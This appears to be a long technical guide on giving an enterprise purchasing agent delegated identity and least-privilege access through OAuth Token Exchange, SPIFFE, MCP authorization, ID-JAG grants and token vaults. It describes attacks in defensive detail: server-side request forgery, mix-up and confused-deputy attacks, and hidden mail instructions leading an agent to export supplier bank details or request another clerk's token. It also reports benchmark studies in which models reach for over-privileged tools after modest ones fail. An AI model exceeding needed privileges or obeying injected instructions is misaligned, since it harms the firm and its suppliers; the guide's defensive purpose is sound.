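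Token Exchange lets the server narrow a token at each step but doesn't require it to, so the firm needs a rule that no exchange may add a permission. The standard also requires the receiving system to base its decision on the subject and the current actor, with earlier actors listed for information only. The supplier database would therefore log that the purchasing agent started the work, but a database that strictly followed the standard would not refuse the request for that reason.

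When the agent runs overnight on a schedule, no clerk is present. The agent can obtain a token in its own name, and the firm has to record elsewhere which employee is responsible for it. Using a clerk's authority for a later run usually requires storing a refresh token. According to the minutes of the WIMSE group's July meeting at IETF 126, Paul Carlton presented a proposal to avoid this and agreed with another participant's suggestion to discuss it in the OAuth working group.

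### Tokens for a single transaction

An access token usually works for many requests until it expires. This is a problem in a large application such as the payment system, where one request may pass through a dozen small services. If each service forwards the agent's access token, a copy may end up in a log or crash report, and a thief could use that copy to draft a different payment.

Transaction Tokens, another IETF draft, replaces the access token with a new one when a request enters the application. For a payment to Halden, the new token would contain the amount (€8,400), a unique transaction number, and the identities of the clerk and the agent. A thief who found the token couldn't raise the amount to €84,000 or use it for another payment, and it would expire quickly.

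Sheffer found a gap where a service exchanges a transaction token for a new access token to call another system. Transaction tokens have no standard field for scope, so it is unclear how the new access token would keep the old one's limits. The July version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft still allows the exchange. The purchasing firm doesn't build its payment system, so this is mostly a question for the vendor.

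### Uber's production design

Uber has built most of these pieces into one working system. Mathew, Borole and Huang (2026), in *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents*, use a false alert to show why it was needed. An engineer asks an on-call agent to look into the alert, that agent passes the job to an investigation agent, and a monitoring agent then proposes a code change to fix the alert's settings. Under the old arrangement, the proposed change included no record of the engineer.

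In the new design, a program first gets a SPIFFE certificate from SPIRE. The certificate identifies the program but not the agent inside it, so Uber also keeps a registry of which agent may run in which program. To call another agent, the first agent's software sends its certificate, the token it received and the name of the agent it is calling to a central token service. The service checks the registry and issues a token that is valid only for that destination and only for minutes. Each exchange adds a participant to the list inside the token. By the time a request reaches the gateway in front of Uber's internal tools, the list might read "engineer, on-call agent, investigation agent".

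Uber based the exchange on RFC 8693 but customised it. Unlike a strictly standard database, its gateway can consider the whole list when deciding on a request. InfoQ (2026) compares the design with advice from the identity company Auth0, which recommends checks at several layers and credentials that last for one task.

Thousands of internal agents use the system, and 99% of token exchanges take less than 40 milliseconds. Even 30 exchanges at 40 milliseconds each would add only 1.2 seconds to a task. Mathew and colleagues report speed and adoption but not whether the design has prevented or shortened any incident. Uber's older agents also have to move to the new software, and until they do, their calls may leave gaps in the list.

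Uber had a head start because it had already adopted SPIFFE. Its earlier engineering post on the adoption describes 4,500 services on hundreds of thousands of machines in four clouds. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* argues that most companies will never have the engineers to build such a system. Okta sells an alternative to building one, but its claim is surely right for a firm of 500 people.

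### Whether existing standards fit together

Uber had to adapt the standards before they would work together. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined what the standards achieve without such adaptation. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output and asked whether the agent could still exceed the authority it had been given. They derived eight requirements from four attacks, then judged from the specifications which of nine standards met each requirement.

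| Requirement | Standards that fully provide it |
|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Authority can only narrow | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen token is useless elsewhere | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys rotate automatically | SPIFFE |
| Revocation reaches every checkpoint promptly | None |
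| Tamper-evident record of every action | None |
| Decisions happen outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let a holder add restrictions but never remove them. Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the building blocks exist and that nobody had combined them for agents that delegate to other agents. By their own ratings, though, combining all nine standards would still leave revocation and record-keeping only partly covered. Some of these ratings are debatable, since they rate MCP differently on rotation, revocation and records in a separate table of the same paper.

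They also examined four common tools for building or connecting agents. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph to see whether forbidden calls went through, read the code for CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default, although none of the three is presented as an authorization system. MCP partly met some of the requirements.

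To show that the pieces can be combined, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines of code that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token for each delegation. They ran 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker took over a sub-agent. With a shared, unrestricted token, the attacker could perform all 8,100 possible actions, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker. These figures follow directly from the setup, because the shared token gives the sub-agent every permission while the broker gives it only those for its task. The more useful result is that the broker's figure does not grow as the firm connects more applications.

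The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but random guesses at a cryptographic signature should always fail. In a more informative test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could present the victim's SPIFFE identity, so binding is only as strong as the attestation behind it. Each exchange took about 5 microseconds on a laptop, thousands of times less than Uber's 40-millisecond limit for a working service.

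The broker can block a confused deputy, as claimed, only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's task, because a confused deputy already has permission. If the task includes changing Halden's bank details, the broker will let the agent enter a fraudster's account number. The tests used no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

### The dispute over a new kind of identity

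In a draft whose six co-authors include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as just another workload, which can use SPIFFE or WIMSE for identity and OAuth for delegation. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, attributes the problem to an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards.

The WIMSE group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the IETF's September record. Adoption makes the draft the group's starting point, not a finished standard. Sheffer supported the draft but said in June that it felt like a "shopping list of standards", because it did not explain when a company needs WIMSE, OAuth or both. In July another participant, Hank, opposed the draft for mixing up definitions, and a third, Pam, doubted that all agents are workloads.

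The July text also has a large gap. It assumes that someone will turn the agent's task, usually a sentence or two of ordinary language, into a list of permissions, but puts the method outside its scope. For the purchasing agent, this means deciding from "deal with the new invoices" whether suppliers:write is necessary.

Critics who want a new approach mostly point to chains of agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, finds that OAuth handles a single delegation well but not several in a row. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, while an agent's situation changes. They would treat each delegation as a contract whose conditions the system checks at every request, such as whether the agent is on the company network. Their method adds these conditions to a company's existing access rules, so the company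 would not have to start again.

*AIP* (2026) goes further and proposes a new type of token. It lists seven properties that agent identity needs and finds no existing solution with more than four. One of its criticisms is that OAuth tokens contain no delegation chain. This is true of basic OAuth, but Token Exchange adds one, and Uber runs a modified version of Token Exchange for thousands of agents. Another criticism is that OAuth needs a central authorization server. That may be a weakness between strangers on the internet, but the purchasing firm already has such a server and wants one place where it can switch the agent off.

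NIST began by asking, in a February concept paper by Booth and colleagues, how agents differ from other software and which standards might need to change. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. Khoury and Cerda, in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, strongly supported building on existing standards. SpruceID (2026) preferred to assign identity and permissions together to the closed environment in which an agent runs, which would avoid the friction of an OAuth approval for every interaction.

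In a later post, NIST mostly favors the existing standards but accepts that they will have to develop. Some readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. That is correct, but it would be equally true of any new token format, so it supports checking individual actions more than a new kind of identity.

NIST's project on agent identity and authorization may not settle the matter, because it covers agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources, for which existing standards are weakest. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is still collecting comments through its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term).

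Agents that serve several people are harder to handle, even inside one company, and South found no popular protocol for them. If the purchasing agent works for three clerks and one leaves, the firm wants to withdraw only that clerk's authority. VERA, a research system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), does this by revoking single links in a map of delegations. The shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path remains. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) takes a middle position in the wider dispute by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with a signed credential that describes the agent, its user and its limits.

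The purchasing firm doesn't need to wait for the outcome, because existing standards cover a setup with one authorization server, one or two agents in a chain and a known clerk behind most requests. Firms whose agents deal directly with other companies' agents have more reason to worry.

### What identity services offer

Companies that sell sign-on services have begun to build these standards into their products. Ping Identity's documentation describes how to set up its server to issue delegated tokens through Token Exchange. SPIFFE certificates are optional, as is a step in which a person approves a sensitive transaction. Okta describes deciding what an agent may do each time it acts, based on both the human's identity and the agent's. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID puts agents in their own category, separate from users and ordinary programs.

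Other vendors start from workload identity. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Cryptographically Verifiable SPIFFE Identity is Key to Scaling AI Agents* (2026) promotes a product that issues short-lived SPIFFE identities instead of static keys. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* combines SPIFFE and Token Exchange with Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents, and warns that some of the technology on the company's blog is still under development. South worries that each vendor will build a proprietary identity system, forcing customers to repeat the integration work and maintain several security models.

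The firm needs both a service that issues delegated tokens and a supplier database that reads the actor line in them. If the database records only the subject, only the clerk's name will appear in the log, as if the agent had used the clerk's password. The firm can test this before it signs a contract by having a clerk ask the agent to correct a supplier's phone number and then checking which names appear in the database's change history.

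## Connecting the agent to business applications

The purchasing agent can now prove its identity, but it still needs an access token for each of the 12 applications. Where a connector uses MCP, the agent's software gets the token by exchanging a fixed series of messages with the MCP server and an authorization server. The protocol's maintainers made several of these steps stricter in the 28 July 2026 revision.

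The firm should first find out which of its MCP servers require a token. Authorization is optional in MCP, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, so a server that accepts requests from anyone who can reach it still complies with the protocol. The authorization rules are meant for servers that communicate over the web. A local server, which runs on the same machine as the agent, should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts.

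### Finding the right authorization server

The agent's software starts by sending the supplier server a request without a token. The server refuses, and the refusal contains the address of a file:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="https://suppliers.firm.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
    scope="suppliers:read"
```

That file names the authorization server that issues tokens for the supplier server. The software then fetches a second file, from the authorization server, which lists the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens.

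The agent's software is now fetching addresses that somebody else chose, which exposes it to an attack called server-side request forgery if it follows any address it receives. A malicious MCP server could put the address 169.254.169.254 in its refusal. On the large cloud platforms, a program can fetch its own machine's cloud credentials from that address, which outsiders can't reach. If the agent's software fetches that address and sends back an error message quoting the contents, the attacker has the credentials.

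Secure software accepts only addresses that use encrypted connections (HTTPS), refuses addresses inside private networks, and repeats both checks after every redirect. These checks can still miss an attack, because an attacker's domain name can point to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one a moment later. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also suggests sending the software's requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

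The authorization server's file also contains its issuer identifier, a unique name in the form of a web address. This must match the address the software used to find the file. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a file on attacker.example that names honest.example as its issuer. If the software accepts this file, the attacker can pose as the honest server and defeat a later check that relies on the issuer identifier.

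### Registering the agent's software

An authorization server needs the identity of the program requesting access and a redirect address, where it sends the user's browser after sign-in. An administrator can enter both by hand for the purchasing agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page *Client Registration* (2026) ranks this method, called pre-registration, as the first preference, and it is the obvious choice for a firm with its own authorization server. Pre-registration doesn't scale to MCP as a whole, because nobody can register every client with every authorization server.

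MCP's earlier solution was Dynamic Client Registration, in which a program registers itself by sending its name and redirect address to the authorization server. The server has no good way to check who sent them. An attacker can register a program called "Purchasing Agent" with a redirect address on the attacker's own site, or flood the server with registrations.

The July revision deprecated this method in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) keeps the old one available for authorization servers that don't support the replacement. With a metadata document, the program's client ID is a web address, and the program's publisher puts a short description there:

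```
{
  "client_id":     "https://agentvendor.example/purchasing/client.json",
  "client_name":   "Purchasing Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://agentvendor.example/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches this file, checks that the client_id line matches the file's address exactly, and accepts only the redirect addresses on the list. An impostor can copy the name but cannot publish a file on agentvendor.example. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the method explains that trust comes from control of the domain. A cautious firm can restrict access to domains it knows. Auth0 points out that the method also leaves no registration endpoint for attackers to flood with requests.

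A faulty authorization server accepts a redirect address that only begins like an approved one. Even a correct server can be fooled when the agent runs on a user's laptop, because the redirect address is then "localhost", meaning the same machine. Another program on the laptop could use the vendor's client ID and wait to receive the browser's redirect. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends an extra warning to the user for localhost redirects and leaves stronger proof of the program's identity optional. The authorization server also fetches files from addresses that strangers supply, so it needs the same protection against server-side request forgery as the agent's software.

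If the agent's software received a secret during pre-registration, it must use that secret only with the authorization server that issued it. Otherwise, someone who broke into the supplier server could edit that server's metadata to name a different authorization server, and the software would send the secret there.

### Signing in through the browser

The agent's software now opens the authorization server's page in the clerk's browser. The clerk signs in and approves access, and the server sends the browser back to the redirect address with an authorization code. The software exchanges the code for a token.

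The code travels through the browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless on its own:

```
verifier  = a long random string that the agent's software keeps
challenge = SHA-256(verifier), which goes out with the browser
```

To redeem the code, the software must send the verifier. The authorization server applies SHA-256, a one-way function, to the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. A thief who saw the code and the challenge can't compute the verifier from them.

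Faulty software either sends the verifier itself as the challenge, which an older option in the standard permits, or continues when the authorization server doesn't support PKCE. MCP requires the software to stop if the server's metadata doesn't list PKCE support.

PKCE does not protect against a mix-up attack, in which the agent's software sends a code to the wrong authorization server. Suppose attackers control the authorization server of the firm's calendar application. When the clerk connects the calendar, the attackers' server redirects the browser to the payment system's sign-in page. The clerk signs in, perhaps without noticing the change, and the browser returns with a code for the payment system. The agent's software still treats this as the calendar connection, so it sends the code and the verifier to the attackers. Unless the payment system also requires a secret from the software,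 the attackers can redeem the code and draft payments.

An agent connected to many applications is more exposed to this attack than an ordinary app with one sign-in partner. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* quotes the protocol's own proposal, which calls the attack "more prevalent in MCP's single-client, many-server deployment pattern".

As a defence, the authorization server returns its issuer identifier with the code. The software records the issuer it expects before opening the browser, and it must reject the response if the returned identifier differs by even one character. It must not tidy up the identifiers before comparing them, for instance by removing a final slash.

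The July revision requires the software to check any issuer identifier it receives, but only recommends that authorization servers send one. If a server neither sends the identifier nor advertises that it does, the software may proceed without the check. The maintainers expect to require servers to send it in a later revision. Until then, the firm has to ask each vendor whether its server does.

### One token for one server

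When the software requests the token, it names the server it wants to use, in a field called "resource":

```
resource=https://suppliers.firm.example/mcp
```

The authorization server should issue a token with the supplier server's address as its audience. The supplier server must check the audience of every token it receives. Without this check, whoever runs a malicious calendar server could take the clerk's calendar token and present it to the supplier server.

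A faulty MCP server checks a token's signature and expiry date but not its audience, the server the token was issued for. Nobody will notice in normal use, because legitimate requests go through either way. The firm can test for this fault by sending the supplier server a valid token for the calendar, which the server should refuse with a 401 error. The authorization server may also be at fault if it ignores the resource field. The agent's software must send the field even then, but the resulting token may have no usable audience.

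An MCP server also must not forward the agent's token to another service, a practice MCP calls "token passthrough". The supplier server might be a thin layer in front of the database vendor's own programming interface, and its developer could save work by forwarding the incoming token to that interface. But if the same token works in both places, someone who steals it can call the vendor's interface directly and avoid any limit that the MCP server enforces, such as three changes of bank details a day. The vendor's log may also attribute the requests to the wrong program. And if the MCP server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a token stolen elsewhere can use the server to copy data out.

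The MCP server therefore needs a separate token for the vendor's interface. If the vendor's authorization server supports Token Exchange, the MCP server can use it to get this token and keep both the clerk and the agent on record. The MCP server then holds credentials of its own, which belong on the firm's list of who stores what.

Even with separate tokens, an MCP server can become a confused deputy. Say the contract folder belongs to an outside file-sharing service, and the MCP server in front of it uses one client ID there for everybody:

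1. The clerk approves access once, and the file-sharing service stores a cookie in the clerk's browser to remember it.
2. An attacker registers a program with the MCP server through Dynamic Client Registration, giving a redirect address on the attacker's site, and emails the clerk a link.
3. The clerk clicks. The file-sharing service finds the cookie and skips its consent page, because the request comes from the MCP server's usual client ID.
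4. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's redirect address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token in the clerk's name.

PKCE does not stop this attack, because the attacker's program started the request and has the verifier. A faulty MCP server records that the clerk has consented but not which program the clerk approved. The server has to show its own consent page, with the program's name and the redirect address, before it forwards anyone to the file-sharing service.

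The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that has to keep data between calls returns a reference to it, such as the number of a draft payment. This number is not secret, because it passes through the model's context. The server must therefore check that the draft belongs to the user named in the token, or anyone with the number could edit the draft.

### Replacing 6,000 consents with 12 policies

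The browser step lets each employee decide whether to approve the agent's access. If all 500 employees connected an agent to all 12 applications, they would see 6,000 consent pages in total, and most people stop reading such pages after the first few. Some might connect a personal account by mistake. When an employee left, someone would have to close up to 12 connections.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an optional extension to MCP that moves this decision to the company's identity provider. Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on 18 June that the extension was stable. The administrator sets one policy for each of the firm's 12 applications. The policy for the payment system might allow only purchasing clerks to connect the purchasing agent and draft payments.

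The clerk signs on to the agent's software once, through the identity provider, and the software keeps the resulting identity assertion. To reach the payment system, it sends the assertion to the identity provider and asks for a grant. The identity provider checks the policy and, if the clerk qualifies, returns an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG (JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens). Its main contents would look like this:

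```
{
  "iss":       "https://login.firm.example",
  "sub":       "clerk-27",
  "aud":       "https://auth.payments.example",
  "client_id": "https://agentvendor.example/purchasing/client.json",
  "resource":  "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "scope":     "payments:draft",
  "exp":       "09:05"
}
```

The software presents the ID-JAG to the payment vendor's authorization server, named in the "aud" line, and receives an ordinary access token, which it then uses to call the payment system. The clerk sees no consent page. If the policy excludes the clerk, the software gets an error instead of an ID-JAG.

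The vendor's authorization server still makes its own decision. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) requires it to check that the token is an ID-JAG, that the audience is correct and that the program presenting the token is the one in the client_id line. The server may grant fewer permissions than the ID-JAG lists. The method works only if the vendor already accepts sign-ons from the firm's identity provider, and it is meant for applications in a separate trust domain. The firm's own authorization server, which protects the supplier database, can apply the firm's policy directly when it issues a token.

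Matching the clerk to an account in the payment system is harder than it looks. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), a guide from a company that sells sign-on software, calls it "the actual work". The "sub" line is the stable identifier, but the vendor may match by email address instead for accounts that existed before the firm switched to the new method. If the firm has reassigned a former employee's address to a new employee, matching by email alone could give the new employee access to the former employee's account.

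Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes revocation as immediate, but this holds only for new grants. The software can reuse an ID-JAG until it expires, and an access token it already holds keeps working unless the vendor cancels it. In the worst case, the remaining access is:

```
remaining access = lifetime of the ID-JAG + lifetime of the access token
```

In the sample responses by Parecki and colleagues, the grant lasts five minutes and the access token 24 hours, so a dismissed clerk's agent could continue for 24 hours and five minutes. These lifetimes are illustrative and aren't recommendations. With a ten-minute access token, the agent could continue for only 15 minutes, so the firm should ask the vendor how long its tokens last.

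The ID-JAG also may not identify the agent. The draft has an optional actor field but does not define how an identity provider should fill it in. The payment system can identify the client software that made the request, but if that software runs five agents, the request may not show which one drafted the payment.

Few applications supported the extension at its launch. The Model Context Protocol project listed Okta as the first identity provider to support it, along with seven MCP server vendors, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. None of the seven makes payment systems. Anthropic's version for Claude became generally available on 24 August, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026). If only four of the firm's 12 applications support the extension, the other eight still require up to 4,000 consents.

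Programs that cannot store a secret securely, such as many desktop apps, should still use the browser step. The ID-JAG format may also change because it comes from an IETF draft, not a finished standard. The May version of the draft was valid only until 22 November 2026.

### What the identity provider doesn't see

Central control determines who may connect to which application and with what permissions, but the identity provider is not involved after access is granted. Aptible's *MCP's new enterprise auth solves the easy problem* quotes the extension's specification, which limits the identity provider's visibility to "the process of issuing the access token". In the Halden case, the identity provider's log would record that the clerk's software obtained access to the payment system at nine o'clock, but not that the agent drafted a payment of €8,400 to a new account. The policy would have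 allowed the agent to draft the payment anyway, because drafting payments is its job.

WorkOS points out that users also lose the chance to notice an overly broad request and decline it. That matters little for fraud like Halden's, since a consent page appears before the agent has read any mail. It matters more for mistakes in the permissions. A clerk who approves too much exposes one account, whereas an administrator who ticks the wrong box might expose 500 at once, so a second person should review changes to these 12 policies.

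### Keeping tokens away from the model

Once everything is connected, the agent's software may need 12 access tokens for each user, along with refresh tokens and identity assertions. The model doesn't need any of these credentials. A token vault is a service that stores them encrypted and releases one only when the software is about to make a call.

Suppose the model generates a call to look up Halden Packaging. The agent's software requests a token from the vault for this clerk and the supplier server. If the last access token has expired, the vault uses the stored refresh token to get a new one. The software attaches the token to the call and keeps it out of the model's context. In a stricter design, a gateway outside the agent's software adds the token, so the software never holds it either.

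The software must take the clerk's identity from its own record of the run, not from anything the model writes. If the model could fill in the user's name, a sentence in an email might lead it to write another clerk's name, such as "clerk-12", and the vault would release that clerk's token.

Tokens can still reach the model by accident. MCP forbids putting them in web addresses, which often end up in logs and error messages. Local servers are a particular risk because their credentials are in the environment. If the agent has a tool that runs commands on the same machine, one command can print the environment, including the keys, into the context. The firm can avoid this by running the local server under a separate account and giving the key only to that account. It can also search saved contexts for "eyJ", the first three characters of most tokens in JWT format, but this will miss API keys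 and tokens in other formats.

A vault puts many credentials in one place, as Drift's systems did. The damage from a break-in depends mostly on the refresh tokens. An identity provider may accept a refresh token in place of a new sign-on when it issues an ID-JAG, which is convenient for overnight runs. But a thief who has that token and the software's own credentials could request access to every application the clerk's policies allow.

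For programs that can't store a secret securely, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the program uses it. If a thief uses a stolen copy first, the real program's next attempt to use the token fails, which at least gives the firm a sign that something is wrong.

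## Choosing which permissions to grant

An authorization server issues tokens for whatever scopes the firm approves, so someone has to decide which scopes the purchasing agent needs. Its job description lists reading supplier mail, editing supplier records and preparing payments, but applications rarely offer scopes that match those tasks.

### From a job description to a set of scopes

The firm first breaks the job into operations. In the mail system, the agent has to list new messages, read them, download the attached invoices and move finished messages to a folder. It doesn't have to send mail, because the clerk can answer suppliers. Withholding that permission also closes the most obvious route for stealing data through the mailbox. The job doesn't involve the calendar, so the agent should get no calendar token.

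The application's documentation then shows which scopes permit each operation. Suppose the mail system offers five:

| Scope | List | Read | Download attachments | Move | All operations it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail:text | Yes | Yes | | | 6 |
| mail:attachments | | | Yes | | 6 |
| mail:read | Yes | Yes | Yes | | 9 |
| mail:folders | | | | Yes | 4 |
| mail:full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 |

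The firm wants the cheapest set of scopes that covers all four operations, where a scope's cost is the number of operations it permits. Mathematicians call this a covering problem:

```
minimise     the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s
subject to   for every needed operation, the x(s) of the scopes
             that permit it add up to at least 1
where        x(s) = 1 if the firm grants scope s, and 0 if not
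```

Only mail:folders and mail:full permit moving a message. The firm can grant mail:full alone, at a cost of 40. Otherwise it needs mail:folders with either mail:read, for a total of 13, or both mail:text and mail:attachments, for a total of 16. The best choice is mail:folders with mail:read, which has the lowest total cost.

The shortcut of taking the narrowest scope for each operation leads here to the set with a score of 16. That set includes mail:attachments, which also lets the agent upload, replace and delete attachments, three extra operations it doesn't need.

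The same method works if the firm gives some operations more weight than others. For example, it could count an operation that deletes data or sends it out as ten ordinary operations.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) automated this calculation for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The system uses each application's public documentation to determine which scopes permit which operations. The agent submits its planned tool calls, and a solver finds the least permissive scopes to add to those the agent already has. The user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session or permanently. A checker outside the model holds the user's real credentials and blocks any call that the granted scopes don't permit.

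The shortcut of choosing the narrowest scope for each operation can also fail in real applications. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, so the scopes chosen this way may not be the set that grants the least access overall.

Zhu and colleagues also asked five language models to choose the scopes. The commercial models matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time and the open models 20–34%. The test counted the solver's answer as correct, so no model could score higher than the solver, and the models were from 2025. Still, there is little reason to use a model for this, because the solver and the checker add only 1–6% to the running time, while asking a model about a task that spans several applications cost about six cents per request.

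The same solver found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading, which needed scopes permitting 32 operations, but it requested scopes permitting 50, including changing and deleting mail. Claude's optional Google Drive scope permitted 45 operations when 27 would have been enough. The vendors may have changed these settings since, but a firm can repeat the comparison for any connector it buys.

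In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. No real people took part, so it is unclear how carefully anyone would read the confirmation prompts.

MiniScope's more basic weakness is that it counts the operations a scope permits and ignores how much data each one exposes. Google has one calendar scope for reading all events and another for reading only public events. The public one permits more operations, so MiniScope treats it as broader, even though it exposes no private appointments.

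### When no single set is smallest

A solver always returns an answer, but the answer may depend entirely on the cost formula. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examines how often this happens, using Google's published scope tables for 517 programming interfaces and Microsoft's for Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365 data.

Xu compared grants by the operations they permit, without using a formula to score them. One grant counts as smaller than another only if it permits some, but not all, of the other's operations and nothing else. Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, then found every grant that was sufficient for a task and had no smaller sufficient grant. If a task has two or more such grants, none contains another, so the task has no single smallest grant.

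This was true of 3.2% of 2,822 Google tasks and of 29.8–33.3% of Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of authorization. One of the Google tasks is reading the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two scopes are sufficient:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Operations permitted | 286 | 565 |
| Services within reach | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

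A firm worried about leaks would probably choose bigquery, and one worried about damage would choose the read-only scope. (Xu inferred which operations change something mainly from the type of web request, which may be why some operations under the read-only scope are counted as making changes.) MiniScope, which goes by the number of operations, would select bigquery without showing the user the alternative. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

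Microsoft rates most Graph permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't show which of two permissions to grant. In the two main types of authorization, both permissions had the same rating in 67–74% of the pairs that Xu could not rank. For one task, the choice was between a permission that reaches 355 addresses in the interface and one that reaches 11, but Microsoft rates both 4.

Six leading models had to choose the grant with the least additional authority from mixed lists. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they chose a grant that could not be narrowed further and still allow the task. But in 22.1%, they passed over a less risky option, one that was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one.

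Xu's percentages describe generated tasks, and real agents may meet such cases more or less often. The tables also list operations but not which records they apply to. A firm without a solver can probably still keep permissions small by taking the narrowest option at every step. In 23,448 random Google workflows, each within a single interface, this gave the smallest set of permissions for the whole workflow about 99% of the time. A similar shortcut failed in the mail system above, but that may be an unusual case.

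### Agents that pick the stronger tool

One scope may cover both a narrow tool and a much broader one. For example, suppliers:write might let the purchasing agent use a tool that updates a single field, with the usual checks, and another that runs any command on the database. The choice between them then depends on the model.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers six tools that can each complete it, but three have more privileges than the task needs. The first call to each of the lower-privilege tools fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The benchmark measures how often a model uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all the lower-privilege ones.

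Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but in 13 after one modest tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The purchasing agent might therefore choose modest tools under normal conditions but switch to a powerful one when a slow database causes them to fail.

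Safety training against harmful requests did not reliably reduce the use of unnecessarily powerful tools. It cut one model's harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7% on a separate test, but the model's use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to avoid such tools worked better, and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of using them to 27.0%.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) ran the same tasks on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On four models, most of the improvement was only a delay, because the model tried each less powerful tool once and then used a powerful one, even though a second call to any of the less powerful tools would have worked.

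Combining labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. The share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, and no other model that improved this much reached a higher share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely misused a tool, but without labels or instructions it completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually tried each less powerful tool once and then reported the errors. Stopping to report errors is a tolerable failure for an agent that prepares payments.

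Parkinson and colleagues got rates close to the published ones for several models, but for Llama-3.1-8B they got 12.9%, compared with the published 55.9%, so small differences in set-up can change the rates a great deal. Neither study used real tools or the strongest models of late 2026. The firm can avoid depending on these rates by removing the crude tool from the agent's list and having the server refuse calls to it.

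### Asking for more along the way

The firm doesn't have to predict every permission in advance. An MCP connection can start with few scopes and add others when a call fails. Suppose the agent has a token for suppliers:read and tries to correct Halden's phone number. The supplier server refuses and names the missing scope:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
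    scope="suppliers:write"
```

The agent's software then returns to the authorization server, repeats the sign-in steps if necessary, and retries the call with the new token. Under Model Context Protocol, it should request the scopes it requested before as well as those in the refusal, because if it requested only suppliers:write, the new token might no longer permit reading. The software should also limit its retries, or it could keep retrying endlessly after a refusal that no approval can fix.

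The union solves that problem but causes permissions to accumulate. Suppose the database also has a scope called suppliers:export for downloading the whole supplier list, and the agent needs it once, on Thursday:

| Day | Scopes the task needs | Token under the union rule | Fresh token for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | read | read | read |
| Tuesday | read, write | read, write | read, write |
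| Wednesday | read | read, write | read |
| Thursday | read, export | read, write, export | read, export |
| Friday | read | read, write, export | read |

On Friday the agent only needs to look up an address, but a hidden instruction in that day's mail could make it export every supplier's bank details. If we count one unit for each unneeded scope on each day, the total is four under the union rule, eight if all three scopes are granted on Monday, and zero with fresh tokens.

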